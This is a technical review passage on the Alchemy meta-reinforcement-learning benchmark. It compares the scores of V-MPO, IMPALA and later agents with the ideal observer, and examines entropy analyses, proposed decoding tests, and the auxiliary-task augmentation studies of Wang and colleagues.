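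Both agents also used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay reduced a reward's weight in training by 1 per cent. In the 3D game, a reward one full trial later, after 450 decisions, kept only about 1 per cent of its weight. Trials are shorter in the symbolic game, so a reward kept 82 per cent of its weight after one trial and 16 per cent after nine. The 3D agents therefore had almost no incentive to run a test in one trial to help in the next. They still had a reason to use information from earlier potions, because it would raise their score in the current trial.

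After training, the researchers froze the weights and ran each agent on 1,000 test episodes.

### The 2021 scores

The last column below gives the share of the gap closed between the random heuristic (0 per cent) and the ideal observer (100 per cent). It is the score minus 145.7, divided by 138.7.

| Player | Mean episode score | Standard error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D | 140.2 | 1.5 | −4% |
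| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 1.5 | 0% |
| V-MPO, symbolic | 155.4 | 1.6 | 7% |
| V-MPO, 3D | 156.2 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Oracle | 288.5 | 1.5 | 103% |

V-MPO scored about 10 points higher than the random heuristic. That lead is too large to be luck in the choice of test episodes, but it is a small part of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer. IMPALA scored slightly below the heuristic.

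The ideal observer starts every episode without knowing the chemistry but comes within 4.1 points of the oracle. A player who reasons well therefore loses less than 2 per cent of its points by having to find out the rules. The random heuristic, which never finds them out, scores 138.7 points less than the ideal observer. The gain from using the rules is much larger than the loss from finding them out, as in the ten-trial version of the two-potion game.

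The ideal observer could lose at most 4.1 points by planning only one trial ahead, which is the gap between its score of 284.4 and the oracle's 288.5. No player can beat the oracle on average, because once the chemistry is known, nothing done in one trial affects the next. The best possible player without that knowledge must therefore score between 284.4 and 288.5, apart from sampling error.

V-MPO scored almost the same in both versions. If it had mainly struggled to recognise stones or to move its hand, it should have done much better on the symbolic game. Wang and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was working out the hidden structure. The comparison makes perception and movement unlikely as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out other difficulties that both versions share, such as finding the right potion again when its position has changed.

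### Limits of the comparison

An average score depends on how well an agent experiments, remembers, infers and plans. An agent might know what every potion does and still score poorly because it uses them in the wrong order. V-MPO's scores of about 156 are close to those of the random heuristic, which uses no inference, but agents that play differently could score the same. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how many potions the agent used and how much uncertainty its actions removed.

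The random heuristic also isn't the best policy for a player who infers nothing. A stone's marker shows its value after every potion, so a player can recognise success without understanding what caused it. If the eight starting corners were equally likely, a player who used no potions and banked every stone with a positive marker would earn 67.5 points per episode.

Better use of the markers should also beat the random heuristic. An unknown potion can bring a stone to 15 only if the stone is one step away, which the marker shows as a value of 1. A player could apply each potion to a stone worth 1 whenever there was one, and switch stones when its value fell. The random heuristic keeps using potions on a stone that has dropped to −1, even if another stone is worth 1. V-MPO could have gained its extra 10 points from a habit like this, without learning anything about the chemistry.

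If a better player that didn't infer the chemistry scored 170, the benefit of inferring it would be about 114 points instead of 139.

It is also unclear how well the agents represent their algorithms. Wang and colleagues describe their search over training settings as coarse. They tried two or three values each for the learning rate and a few other settings, and took the rest from earlier papers or advice from the algorithms' developers. They add that V-MPO and IMPALA were general-purpose agents built for other tasks, so they were not surprised that the agents were inefficient at Alchemy. The standard errors in the table measure variation between test episodes, not between training runs, although the researchers plotted five to eight separately trained copies for each V-MPO condition.

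### Later agents trained on reward

Ten months after the preprint, AlKhamissi and colleagues reported a much higher score from a much smaller agent. They trained it on the symbolic game with A2C, a standard algorithm that favours actions that earn more reward than the network estimated. Like V-MPO and IMPALA, A2C is model-free, which means the agent does not learn to predict the game and use those predictions to plan.

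The network combines an LSTM with a separate memory that records the stone before and after each use of a potion, the potion's colour and the reward. The memory holds 150 records, enough for a whole episode at 15 steps per trial. At every step, a transformer block compares the records with the current state and passes a summary to the LSTM.

The agent averaged 272.85 points, which closes about 92 per cent of the gap. It had help, however. It chose potions by colour instead of by position in a list, and training included extra penalties:

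- 0.2 points for a potion that had no effect;
- 1 point for choosing a colour that had run out, or a stone already in the cauldron;
- 1 point for using the same colour twice in a row on the same stone.

To find out which changes mattered, AlKhamissi and colleagues restored the benchmark's standard formats one at a time, retraining the agent each time. They also tested each trained agent with its separate memory kept empty and its LSTM still running.

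| Observations | Actions | Memory records | Score | Share of the gap closed | Score with memory empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By colour | By colour | By colour | 272.85 | 92% | 168.88 |
| Standard | By colour | By colour | 243.83 | 71% | 171.59 |
| Standard | Standard | By colour | 156.34 | 8% | 156.70 |
| Standard | Standard | Standard | 158.91 | 10% | 153.40 |

The agent's score falls most with the standard action format, dropping almost 90 points to V-MPO's level. Emptying the memory then makes no difference, so this agent was not using its records at all. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to potion colours changing places in the list between trials, which makes it hard to match a record from one trial to an action in the next.

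The same problem may have lowered V-MPO's score, since V-MPO used the standard format and scored almost the same. This is a guess, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not retrain V-MPO with colour actions, and the two agents differ in size, algorithm and memory.

The agent with all the colour formats scored 236.06, or 65 per cent of the gap, without the extra penalties. AlKhamissi and colleagues confirm on their code page that it never received these penalties in training. Ordinary game reward was thus enough to train an agent to use its memory well, as long as its actions and records were in a convenient form. This is the strongest evidence against reading the 2021 scores as a general failure of model-free reinforcement learning on Alchemy.

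The researchers took the 37-point difference between the two agents as a sign that exploration during training was the bottleneck. That is plausible, but the penalties also apply directly when an agent repeats a potion that has failed, so they may teach it to use its memory as well as to explore more.

A short horizon did not stop this agent from learning to use what it remembered. AlKhamissi and colleagues began training with a discount of 0.7, at which a reward one trial later keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight, and raised it to 0.95 only once the agent had stopped improving.

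The agent still did worse than the ideal observer, mainly when edges were missing and in the early trials. In the 251 test episodes with a full cube, meaning no missing edges, it scored 309.90 against the ideal observer's 313.31. In the other 749, where reaching the top value can require lowering a stone's value first, the published averages imply about 260 for the agent and 275 for the ideal observer. The agent fell behind most often in the first trials, before it had gathered much information.

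The scores with empty memory roughly show how well a player can do with little use of history. The two agents that chose by colour scored 169 to 172 points, still more than 20 above the random heuristic and more than 10 above V-MPO. Their LSTMs may have kept some information from earlier in the episode, so these scores may still reflect some inference. The networks had also learned to play with a full memory, and one trained without it from the start might do better.

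Developers at the University of Texas at Austin had less success with *AMAGO*, their code library for training transformers on long sequences, which uses an algorithm other than V-MPO. They warn in its documentation that symbolic Alchemy has a "hard local max strategy", a way of playing that small changes make worse even though much better strategies exist, and that escaping it can take many samples. They found the game expensive and hard to tune, and say they can usually match the V-MPO score from the 2021 paper. This is weak evidence that V-MPO's plateau was not peculiar to one algorithm or team, since they give no figure and have never used Alchemy in their published results.

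Few other model-free scores on Alchemy appear to exist. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) took a model-based approach. They trained a transformer to predict the symbolic version of the game and used its predictions to search for good moves.

### Human players

Wang and colleagues published no human scores, although they thank a colleague for gathering human benchmarks. They say only that many players find the game interesting and challenging, and that in informal tests, motivated players with enough training developed sophisticated strategies and performed well. They do not say how many people played, how much they practiced or how close anyone came to 284 points. No formal study of people playing Alchemy appears to have followed.

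Such a study would be most useful for measuring how much practice the game requires. An episode of the 3D game takes ten minutes, so the agents' 4.44 million training episodes amount to about 84 years of continuous play.

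## What the agents did inside an episode

Wang and colleagues chose V-MPO over IMPALA for closer study because it had scored slightly higher. When they watched it play symbolic Alchemy, it seemed to dip stones into potions almost at random until a stone reached a high value. To test this impression, they counted the potions it used, sorted its moves by their effects, calculated how much those moves had revealed about the chemistry, and compared its choices with those of two artificial players.

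### How many potions it used

A player who learns the chemistry should need fewer potions as the episode goes on. On a cube with no missing edges, a stone that starts at a random corner is 1.5 steps from the top on average. A player who knows what every potion does, and has potions of the right colours, can therefore get all three stones to the top with four or five potions, while one who picks potions at random often runs out first.

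The ideal observer used fewer potions in trial 10 than in trial 1. V-MPO used more potions than the ideal observer in trial 1 and had not reduced its use by trial 10.

V-MPO's count was high in trial 1, so efficiency from the start cannot explain why it stayed steady.

The count is still a rough measure of knowledge, because the game has no penalty for using potions. A player who knew the chemistry could use one spare potion to move a stone away from its highest value and another to bring it back, and lose only time. The discount factor in V-MPO's training gave the agent only a weak incentive to avoid such detours.

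### What the potions did to the stones

Wang and colleagues also sorted moves by whether they raised a stone's value, lowered it or had no effect. In trial 1, many of the ideal observer's potions had no effect, because it was still testing what they did. In later trials, it used only potions that changed a stone's value. V-MPO's mix of moves was the same in the last trial as in the first.

The agents in this comparison played the 3D game but also received the symbolic version's list of numbers. This gave V-MPO an exact description of every stone and potion, so difficulty recognizing them in the images is unlikely to explain the result.

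The sign of experimenting is a change in the mix of potion outcomes during the episode. Potions that do nothing are not enough evidence on their own, because random play also wastes many. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison for their own agent, which scored 272.85. Much like the ideal observer, it used many potions without effect in the first trial and more that raised a stone's value in the last. The random heuristic played the same way in both trials. The comparison can therefore detect learning within an episode in a trained network, and on this measure V-MPO resembled the random heuristic.

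### What its moves revealed

If V-MPO's potions had produced little evidence about the chemistry, the agent could hardly have played better. Wang and colleagues measured that evidence with posterior entropy, the logarithm of the number of chemistries consistent with the results of the agent's actions.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit removed halves the number of possibilities. If eight chemistries are possible, the entropy is 3 bits. A test that rules out four of them lowers it to 2 bits, and it reaches 0 when only one chemistry is left. For the small, purple, pointed stone in the earlier worked example, the values are:

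| What the player has seen | Chemistries still possible | Posterior entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 167,424 | 17.4 |
| The stone, worth −1 | 15,696 | 13.9 |
| Green turns it blue, worth 1 | 1,152 | 10.2 |
| Yellow makes it large, worth 15 | 88 | 6.5 |

The logarithm of the count equals the entropy only if all remaining chemistries are equally likely. The general formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each chemistry. In the last row of the table, the full cube has a probability of about 42 per cent, so the exact entropy is about 5.0 bits. The logarithm of the count overstates the uncertainty when the probabilities are unequal, but both measures fall to 0 when one chemistry is left.

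Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy at the end of trial 1 and at the end of the episode, and found that V-MPO's actions, like the ideal observer's, had effectively revealed the chemistry. But V-MPO kept using too many potions and scoring poorly, so they concluded that it wasn't using information its actions had "inadvertently revealed".

This does not mean that V-MPO chose its tests well, because any player who uses that many potions will see many results. For example, if the game draws potion colours evenly, a set of twelve will lack both colours of a given pair in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Wang and colleagues did not plot the entropy for the random heuristic, which would have shown how much a player reveals just by using potions freely.

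A separate program calculates posterior entropy from the record of moves, with perfect recall and full knowledge of the invariant rules, so the measure also doesn't show what the network remembers. The random heuristic's moves would lower the entropy too, even though the heuristic has no memory.

Revealing a fact, representing it and using it are therefore different things. Suppose a green potion turns a purple stone blue in trial 1. This reveals that red potions turn blue stones purple for the rest of the episode. The network represents that fact if its internal activity differs consistently between episodes where red does this and episodes where it doesn't. It uses the fact if that difference affects which potions it picks. V-MPO's moves revealed the chemistry, but its potion counts and action types suggest that it did not use that information. Neither result shows whether its memory represented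 the chemistry.

### Whether it knew that potions come in pairs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned one specific rule, that potion colours come in opposite pairs. They borrowed a method that cognitive scientists use to study people. The researcher writes two artificial players, identical except that only one has the rule built in, and checks which better predicts the real player's choices.

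Both artificial players keep a belief state and update it after every potion. One updates it knowing the pairs, and the other ignores them. To choose a move, each predicts the result of every available move one step ahead and adds up the values of the stones that would then be present. It picks move *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(βV(*a*)) / Σ exp(βV(*a*′))

where V(*a*) is the expected total after move *a*, and the sum runs over all available moves *a*′. The parameter β determines how strongly the player favours better moves. At 0, it chooses completely at random.

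The two players can disagree. Suppose a green potion has just turned a purple stone blue and raised its value to 1, one step from the maximum. No edges are missing, and the only other potions are red and yellow. The player who knows the pairs can tell that red would turn the stone purple again and lower its value by 2 points. Yellow has four possible effects. One adds 14 points, one subtracts 2 and two do nothing, so the average gain is 3.

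The player who ignores the pairs thinks red and yellow could each have any of the five effects that green does not have. One of those effects adds 14 points, two subtract 2 points each and two leave the score unchanged, so the player expects an average gain of 2 points from either potion.

| Potion | Expected change, knowing the pairs | Expected change, ignoring the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −2 | +2 |
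| Yellow | +3 | +2 |

If an agent picks red as often as yellow in such situations, the second player fits its choices better. Wang and colleagues fitted both artificial players to each agent's recorded moves by maximum likelihood, which finds the settings that make those moves most probable. The player that knew the pairs was the better fit for the ideal observer, and the one that ignored them was the better fit for both the random heuristic and V-MPO.

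This is good evidence that V-MPO did not use the pairs, but not that it played like the second player in other ways. The second player learns from every potion and the random heuristic learns nothing, yet the second player was also the better match for the random heuristic. The comparison only ranks two models, and both may describe V-MPO badly. Both also look only one step ahead, so neither can account for a player lowering a stone's value to get round a missing edge.

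The pairs are also the same in every episode, so an agent would normally learn them over many episodes and store them in its weights. An agent that never learned them could still find out within an episode what each of the six colours does, but it would need more potions. So the result is stronger evidence that the agents failed to learn across episodes than that they failed to learn within one.

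### Tests for the other rules

Wang and colleagues fitted models for only one of the five invariant rules. AlKhamissi and colleagues devised a simpler method that covers more of them, and applied it to their own agent. They counted potions that had no effect and that a player who understood a given rule would not have used:

- *Consistency:* using a colour that has already failed on a stone that looked the same.
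- *Parallelism:* using red on a pointed stone after seeing red make another stone pointed.
- *Missing edges:* trying a potion again on the same kind of stone after it failed there because of a missing edge.
- *Potion pairs:* using yellow for the first time on a small stone after seeing orange make a stone large.

The ideal observer never made these mistakes. Their agent made far fewer than the random heuristic, but it still wasted many potions in the tests for parallelism and pairs, even though it closed about 92 per cent of the gap in score. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) warn in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* that evaluations can fail to show whether meta-learning uses the structure of its tasks. This agent is a good example, because its score alone would suggest a fuller grasp of the rules than its moves do.

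Its training had also penalised using potions that had no effect. These tests count the same potions, so some of its lead over the random heuristic may come from a general habit of avoiding them. V-MPO's training had no such penalty. Running the same counts on V-MPO's recorded games would show whether it ignored all four rules or only the pairs.

### Never inferred, or inferred and not used

When Wang and colleagues discuss the entropy, they write that V-MPO failed to use the information. In their closing discussion they make a stronger claim, that their analyses demonstrated "a frank absence of structure learning and latent-state inference". Behaviour alone cannot establish this, because an agent that worked out the chemistry but ignored it could make exactly the same moves as one that never worked it out.

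In the symbolic game, for example, V-MPO might have learned what pink potions do but failed to find them after their positions in the list changed. It would then have used too many potions, played the last trial like the first, and shown no sign of knowing the potion pairs.

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) favour the explanation that V-MPO never inferred the chemistry. They argue that a meta-RL agent's memory acts as a belief state, and that Alchemy is too complex for the agent to form an accurate one. Their experiments used two much simpler games. In one, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, one that always gave 1 point and one that always gave 0. They wiped one agent's memory after every pull but told it which lever was good from the second pull on. It averaged 9.5 points, the same as an ordinary agent.

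The similar scores and behaviour suggest that the ordinary agent's memory stored which lever was good and little else that mattered. But as in the two-potion game, repeating successes and switching after failures is also a perfect policy, so the result cannot distinguish that habit from a belief state. The researchers did not test their explanation on Alchemy.

There is also evidence that a network can infer hidden facts without using them well. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on several prediction tasks, including one based on Alchemy. In some of their networks, one part compressed the examples into a short summary and another part made predictions from it. The summary often contained the right hidden variables, but the second part did not use them properly in unfamiliar cases.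 This shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely in V-MPO, because these networks learned from prediction errors and their design forced them to summarise.

A result from reward-based training suggests the opposite. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) measured how much information a network's memory shared with the correct belief state during training. The overlap grew for variables that mattered for choosing actions and shrank for those that did not. If V-MPO's policy never came to depend on the chemistry, training put little pressure on its memory to record the chemistry. This makes it somewhat more likely that the agent never inferred the chemistry, but only examining the network's internal state could settle the question.

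Examining a network's internals can overturn a conclusion drawn from its behaviour. Earlier behavioural studies had suggested that meta-RL agents plan with a model of their task. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that had learned to navigate grid worlds. By reading out the networks' activity and blocking parts of their attention, the researchers found a strategy that was neither standard planning nor standard model-free learning. They acknowledge that agents trained on other tasks may differ.

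### What a decoding test would involve

Wang and colleagues report no attempt to read the chemistry from V-MPO's memory. A decoding test would do this in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained agent, let it play many episodes, and record the activity of its network after every move.
2. Calculate what the ideal observer would believe if it had seen the same moves and results. A suitable target is the probability that each potion colour raises or lowers each coordinate.
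3. Fit a simple, usually linear, map from the recorded activity to those probabilities.
4. Check how well the map predicts them in new episodes with other chemistries.

The map has to be simple because a transformer can look back over its stored inputs. A powerful decoder could infer the chemistry from the raw record of potions and results, even if the V-MPO agent had not.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on small recurrent networks that had learned to predict rewards in two simple tasks with an odour cue, training twelve networks on each task. A linear map from the networks' activity explained 61 per cent of the variation in the correct beliefs on one task and 67 per cent on the other. For untrained networks, the figures were 38 and 41 per cent, because even random connections preserve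 some trace of recent inputs. Without a comparison with untrained networks, a score of 40 per cent from V-MPO might look like evidence of inference.

A second comparison should use only what is visible at that moment. The stones' appearance and markers already rule out most chemistries, so a decoder could do fairly well without any information from memory.

The test should also cover every layer of V-MPO's transformer. In a different six-layer transformer, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found that a linear decoder's accuracy at identifying hidden goals jumped from 30 to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network. Tests at several points in training could also show whether V-MPO's agent started to track the chemistry and later stopped. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*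 (2025) ran such tests on an agent that played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

If the decoder beat both comparisons by a wide margin, that would mean V-MPO had inferred at least part of the chemistry but used it poorly. Otherwise, it would be much more likely that V-MPO never inferred the chemistry, although the network might still store the information in a form that a linear decoder can't recover.

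Successful decoding would not show that the information affects V-MPO's choices. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) repeats the standard caution that a decoder's accuracy does not identify the mechanism a network uses. Researchers could test for an effect on choices by altering the network's activity so that the decoder's output changes from "red makes stones small" to "red makes stones large", then checking whether the agent changes which stones it dips in red.

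AlKhamissi and colleagues examined single units in their own agent. In 15.6 per cent of its transformer's output units, activity was positive when the agent chose one colour and negative when it chose the opposite. None of the LSTM units did this. Most responded when particular stones had positive or negative values, and no unit responded to a stone's position on the cube apart from its value.

The pattern in the transformer units suggests that the agent learned the colour pairs, which never change, during training. It does not show whether the agent had inferred what those colours did in the current episode. AlKhamissi and colleagues also do not report how many units would show such a pattern by chance.

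Anyone who wanted to decode V-MPO's memory would probably have to retrain the agent, because Wang and colleagues do not list trained networks among the material they released.

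## What changed when agents were given extra inputs or extra training tasks

To score well at Alchemy, an agent has to recognise stones and potions, choose useful tests, remember the results, work out the chemistry from them and plan which potions to use. Wang and colleagues could tell from V-MPO's scores and moves that it had failed at some step, but not which one. They therefore trained new copies of the agent with help on particular steps, to see which kind of help raised the score.

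Because V-MPO was unsuccessful on Alchemy, the team ran what they called augmentation studies, giving the agent extra inputs or training tasks. Researchers more often use ablation, which removes parts of a successful system to find out which ones it needs. The team stresses that an agent given extra help has not solved the benchmark.

### The grid of conditions

The experiments varied three things:

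- the setting, which was symbolic Alchemy, the 3D game, or the 3D game with the symbolic version's list of numbers as an additional input;
- the extra information about the chemistry, which was nothing, the ideal observer's belief state, or the true chemistry;
- the training objective, which was reward alone, or reward plus an auxiliary task of predicting simple features of the stones and potions.

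That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions, and Wang and colleagues trained several copies of V-MPO for each. Agents with extra input received it during both training and testing. The results therefore show what V-MPO can learn to do with that help, but not whether the original agent, trained without it, could have used the chemistry if given it only in the test.

The true chemistry came as a string of ones and zeros. For a related prediction task, the team describe a code of 28 numbers that covers every part of it:

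| Part of the chemistry | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Which of the four rotations the stones have | 4 |
| Which axes of the stone map are reflected | 3 |
| Which of the six ways the colour pairs match the axes | 6 |
| Which axes of the potion map are reflected | 3 |
| Which of the cube's edges are open | 12 |

In the worked example with no missing edges, the last twelve numbers are all 1. If colour can change only on large stones, two of them are 0.

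This code describes the chemistry completely, but the agent still has to work out how to use it. To predict what a green potion will do to a particular stone, the agent has to combine several parts of the code with the stone's appearance. It then has to plan a good order for using the potions on the table.

The belief state reveals less than the true chemistry would. The ideal observer's program updates it as the agent plays and supplies it to the agent as a vector. The agent therefore doesn't have to do the remembering or inference itself, but it still has to decide which potions to try and how to use what they reveal.

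The table shows what each agent still had to do for itself when it trained on reward alone.

| Setting | No extra input | Belief state | True chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Test, remember, infer, plan | Test, plan | Plan |
| 3D with symbolic observations | Test, remember, infer, plan, move | Test, plan, move | Plan, move |
| 3D | Test, remember, infer, plan, move, recognise | Test, plan, move, recognise | Plan, move, recognise |

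A low score for the symbolic agent given the true chemistry would suggest a problem with planning. If that agent did well but the one given the belief state did badly, the problem would likely be choosing tests. If both did well and only the agent without extra input did badly, the problem would be remembering or inferring. Comparing the rows separates these problems from difficulties with movement and vision.

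### Extra information in the symbolic game

Wang and colleagues plotted the scores for these conditions without printing the values, but they describe how the conditions ranked. When given the true chemistry, the symbolic agent scored very near the ideal observer. When given the belief state, it scored somewhat lower, but still far above the agent with no extra input, which scored close to the random heuristic.

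Agents scored high when given the true chemistry, so poor planning is unlikely to have been the main cause of the original failure. The same network, trained with the same algorithm and rewards, could learn to use a known chemistry to make valuable stones. It did this with the standard list of potions and the standard actions, so the format did not prevent it from using the chemistry it was given.

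An agent given only the belief state will inevitably score somewhat lower than one given the true chemistry, because it has to use some potions to find out the rules. The narrow gap between the ideal observer and the oracle shows that a good player loses little this way. Any larger difference between the two V-MPO agents would have to come from something else, such as poorly chosen tests or trouble interpreting a vector that represents many possible chemistries at once.

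With the belief state, the agent also used clearly fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, as the ideal observer does. Its play was now closer to that of an artificial player that knew about potion pairs than to that of one that ignored them, whereas the original V-MPO had matched the player that ignored them.

This is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem. The ideal observer's program has the potion pairs built in, so when a green potion turns a purple stone blue, the updated belief state rules out every chemistry in which the red potion doesn't do the reverse. An agent that receives this belief state as input could use the pairs without having learned the rule. The result shows that V-MPO could use the pairs once they were in its input.

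The belief state supplies a memory of past results, the inference from them, and the invariant rules that inference depends on, so its success does not show which of these V-MPO lacked. A vector listing only past tests and their results would separate the effect of memory from that of inference. The agent built by AlKhamissi and colleagues comes close to this because its separate memory held such records, but it also chose potions by colour, so its score does not isolate the effect of the memory.

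### Why the same information helped less in 3D

In the 3D game, the belief state and the true chemistry both raised V-MPO's score, but by much less than in the symbolic game. Wang and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that using the information in 3D takes much longer sequences of actions, because the agent has to walk to a stone, grab it and carry it to a potion. The other is that the information is harder to connect with a camera image than with a list of stones and potions.

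An agent that knows the full chemistry can use it only if it can also identify the stones and potions in the image. For example, knowing that green potions make small stones large helps only if the agent can tell which patch of the image is a green potion and which stones are small.

To separate the two explanations, the team gave 3D agents the symbolic list as well as the image. This removed most of the difficulty of recognising objects, but the agents still had to move around the 3D world, which took long sequences of actions.

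| Setting | No extra input | Belief state or true chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Close to the random heuristic | Far higher, and very near the ideal observer with the true chemistry |
| 3D | Close to the random heuristic | Higher, but with a much smaller gain |
| 3D with symbolic observations | Close to the random heuristic | Comparable to the symbolic game |

When the 3D agents received both the symbolic list and information about the chemistry, their performance approached that of the ideal observer. Long action sequences therefore cannot explain why the chemistry information had helped so little before. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents could not connect that information with their internal representation of the image.

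In the 3D game, adding a symbolic list of what was on the table helped the agent only when it also had information about what potions do. The agent had trouble both identifying what was on the table and learning the chemistry, but an experiment that added only the list would have wrongly suggested that vision was not a problem. V-MPO's almost equal scores in the 3D and symbolic games could not reveal the problem with vision either, because without the chemistry both agents scored near the random heuristic.

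Training time may also explain part of the difference between settings. Wang and colleagues report that V-MPO learned faster in symbolic Alchemy than in 3D, even though the 3D agents had a head start from a trained teacher. A 3D agent given the true chemistry might have improved further with more practice. If so, the symbolic list would have helped the agent learn faster a skill that it could eventually have learned from images.

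### Training the agent to count

An auxiliary task can improve a network's representation without changing its input. The task gives the network extra outputs and penalises errors in them. These outputs share most of the network with the policy, so training them also changes the internal representation the policy depends on.

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of auxiliary task. In feature prediction, one set of outputs gives 13 counts for the stones: how many have each of the three possible sizes, colours and shapes, and how many have each of the four values. Another set gives the number of potions of each of the six colours. The training objective adds the squared errors in these counts to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

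total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 2.4 × stone error + 0.6 × potion error

In the other task, chemistry prediction, the agent predicts the 28 numbers that describe the true chemistry, and the prediction error has a weight of 10. The team chose the weights so that the losses would have roughly equal influence on the shared parts of the network.

The counts are very simple. Suppose that, in the worked chemistry, the table holds three stones:

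- a small, purple, pointed stone worth −1;
- a large, purple, pointed stone worth 1;
- a small, blue, round stone worth −1.

The correct outputs include 2 small stones and 1 large, 2 purple and 1 blue, and 2 stones worth −1. If the agent uses a green potion on the small purple stone, that stone turns blue and its value rises to 1. The correct outputs are then 1 purple stone and 2 blue, with only 1 stone worth −1 and one fewer green potion. The agent never has to predict what a potion will do next.

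In symbolic Alchemy, training on feature prediction raised the agent's score close to the ideal observer's, even without the belief state or the true chemistry as input. Both its potion use and the remaining uncertainty about the chemistry fell from the first trial to the last. Wang and colleagues describe this as the only case in their study where an agent showed respectable meta-learning without privileged information at test time.

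The result is striking because the symbolic agent could already see everything it had to predict. Only the chemistry is hidden in symbolic Alchemy (*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). To count the red potions, the network has to add up the unused red entries in its list, which takes no memory or knowledge of the chemistry. The auxiliary task gave the agent a new training signal but no new facts, either in training or in the test.

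In the symbolic game used in the 2021 experiments, adding an auxiliary task was enough for an agent to succeed, even though the chemistry stayed hidden. An agent with the same network design and the same reward from the game failed without the task. It is therefore wrong to say that agents succeeded only when the hidden structure was revealed to them. The Alchemy paper encourages this reading in its closing discussion, which says that agents can do well if the structure becomes fully observable, "especially if auxiliary tasks are introduced".

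In the 3D game, the agent has to work out the counts from an image of the stones and potions, and it is trained on correct counts from the game's own program, which a normal player would not receive. The counting task alone did not give 3D agents respectable meta-learning, but combining it with the belief state or the true chemistry produced the highest scores in the full 3D game. Adding the symbolic list as well made little further difference, which suggests that the network had already learned to extract much of the same information from the image by learning to count.

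The 3D agents already had an auxiliary task called pixel control, which trains a network to work out which actions would change parts of the image. V-MPO's 3D training included it with a small weight of 0.001, and the agent still scored close to the random heuristic. Extra training signals do not all help equally, although a larger weight might have changed the result.

### Training the agent to predict the chemistry

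Chemistry prediction looks like the more useful task, because a network that does it well has to infer the hidden rules. Its error measure is cross-entropy. If the correct answer *y* is 0 or 1 and the network outputs *q*, the error is

−[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)]

When the network's observations don't determine *y*, its average error is lowest if *q* equals the probability that *y* is 1 given those observations. At the start of an episode, the best output is 0.5 for each reflection. For each edge it is about 0.78, because an average chemistry is missing about 2.7 of its 12 edges.

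After a green potion turns the small, purple, pointed stone blue, the output for that edge should rise to 1. Only two of the six ways of matching colour pairs to axes remain possible, so their outputs should each rise from one sixth to one half, and the other four should fall to 0. A network that minimised this error would therefore output the probability that the ideal observer assigns to each part of the chemistry.

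Predicting the chemistry helped much less than counting. Wang and colleagues report that it slowed training and increased the differences between copies of the agent. They suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as hard as playing well, while simple counts are easy to learn, useful, and more likely to carry over to new situations.

This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that V-MPO lacked only a direct incentive to infer. Predicting the chemistry gave the agent that incentive at every step, but a task that required no inference helped more. This suggests an earlier problem in how the network represented the stones and potions. An agent cannot infer the chemistry if it cannot reliably keep track of which potion it used on which stone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two tasks also used different error measures, weights and output networks.

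Predicting the chemistry may be more practical in a smaller game. *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration* (2023) simplifies symbolic Alchemy to one stone and six potions to isolate this problem. It trains a transformer on records of play labelled with the true cube, and the transformer outputs a probability for each edge and each possible location of the reward. V-MPO had to predict the chemistry while learning to play with three stones, twelve potions and a changing relation between corners and appearances.

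### Possible reasons why counting helped

Counting may have taught the network to group potions by colour, even though their places in the standard list change. To give six correct totals, the network has to recognise each colour wherever it appears in the list. This would make it easier to connect a test in one trial with a choice in the next.

Experiments by AlKhamissi and colleagues offer some support. Their best agent received the number of potions of each colour as input, the same information V-MPO had to predict. Its score fell when they restored the standard input, and fell much further when they also restored the standard actions.

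With the standard input and actions, V-MPO with feature prediction performed nearly as well as the ideal observer. The standard format is therefore difficult but not impossible, at least for V-MPO's larger transformer. Totals alone cannot explain this result, because the agent needs to know a potion's place in the list in order to act. Knowing that the table holds two pink potions does not tell it where they are in the list. The network would have had to retain each potion's colour while computing the totals, then use it to choose an action.

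Counting also provides much more feedback than the game does. A player can bank at most 30 stones in an episode of 200 steps, so most steps bring no reward. Feature prediction gives the network 19 correct answers to learn from at every step, or 3,800 per episode. This could have helped the network form a usable representation early in training, before it had learned much from rewards. V-MPO already had one source of feedback at every step, since it also learns to estimate future reward, but those estimates depend on the agent's play and are much noisier than a count.

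Wang and colleagues did not run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations. They always trained the stone and potion counts together, so the potion colours might account for the whole benefit or for none of it. Training on each separately would settle that. A task that required some arbitrary calculation from the same list of numbers would show whether any frequent, learnable signal is enough. Switching feature prediction off partway through training would show whether the agent needs it throughout or only at the start.

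### With the chemistry visible, agents did not adapt

The other half of the problem is whether an agent learns within an episode when it has no need to. The agents that received the true chemistry provide evidence on this because the true-chemistry vector, like the card on the table in the two-potion game, removes any reward for such learning.

Wang and colleagues found that agents given the true chemistry used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. Their actions also ruled out fewer possible chemistries than those of agents given the belief state. In the 3D version with symbolic observations, Wang and colleagues also sorted moves by their effects on the stones, and the agent given the true chemistry again played the last trial like the first.

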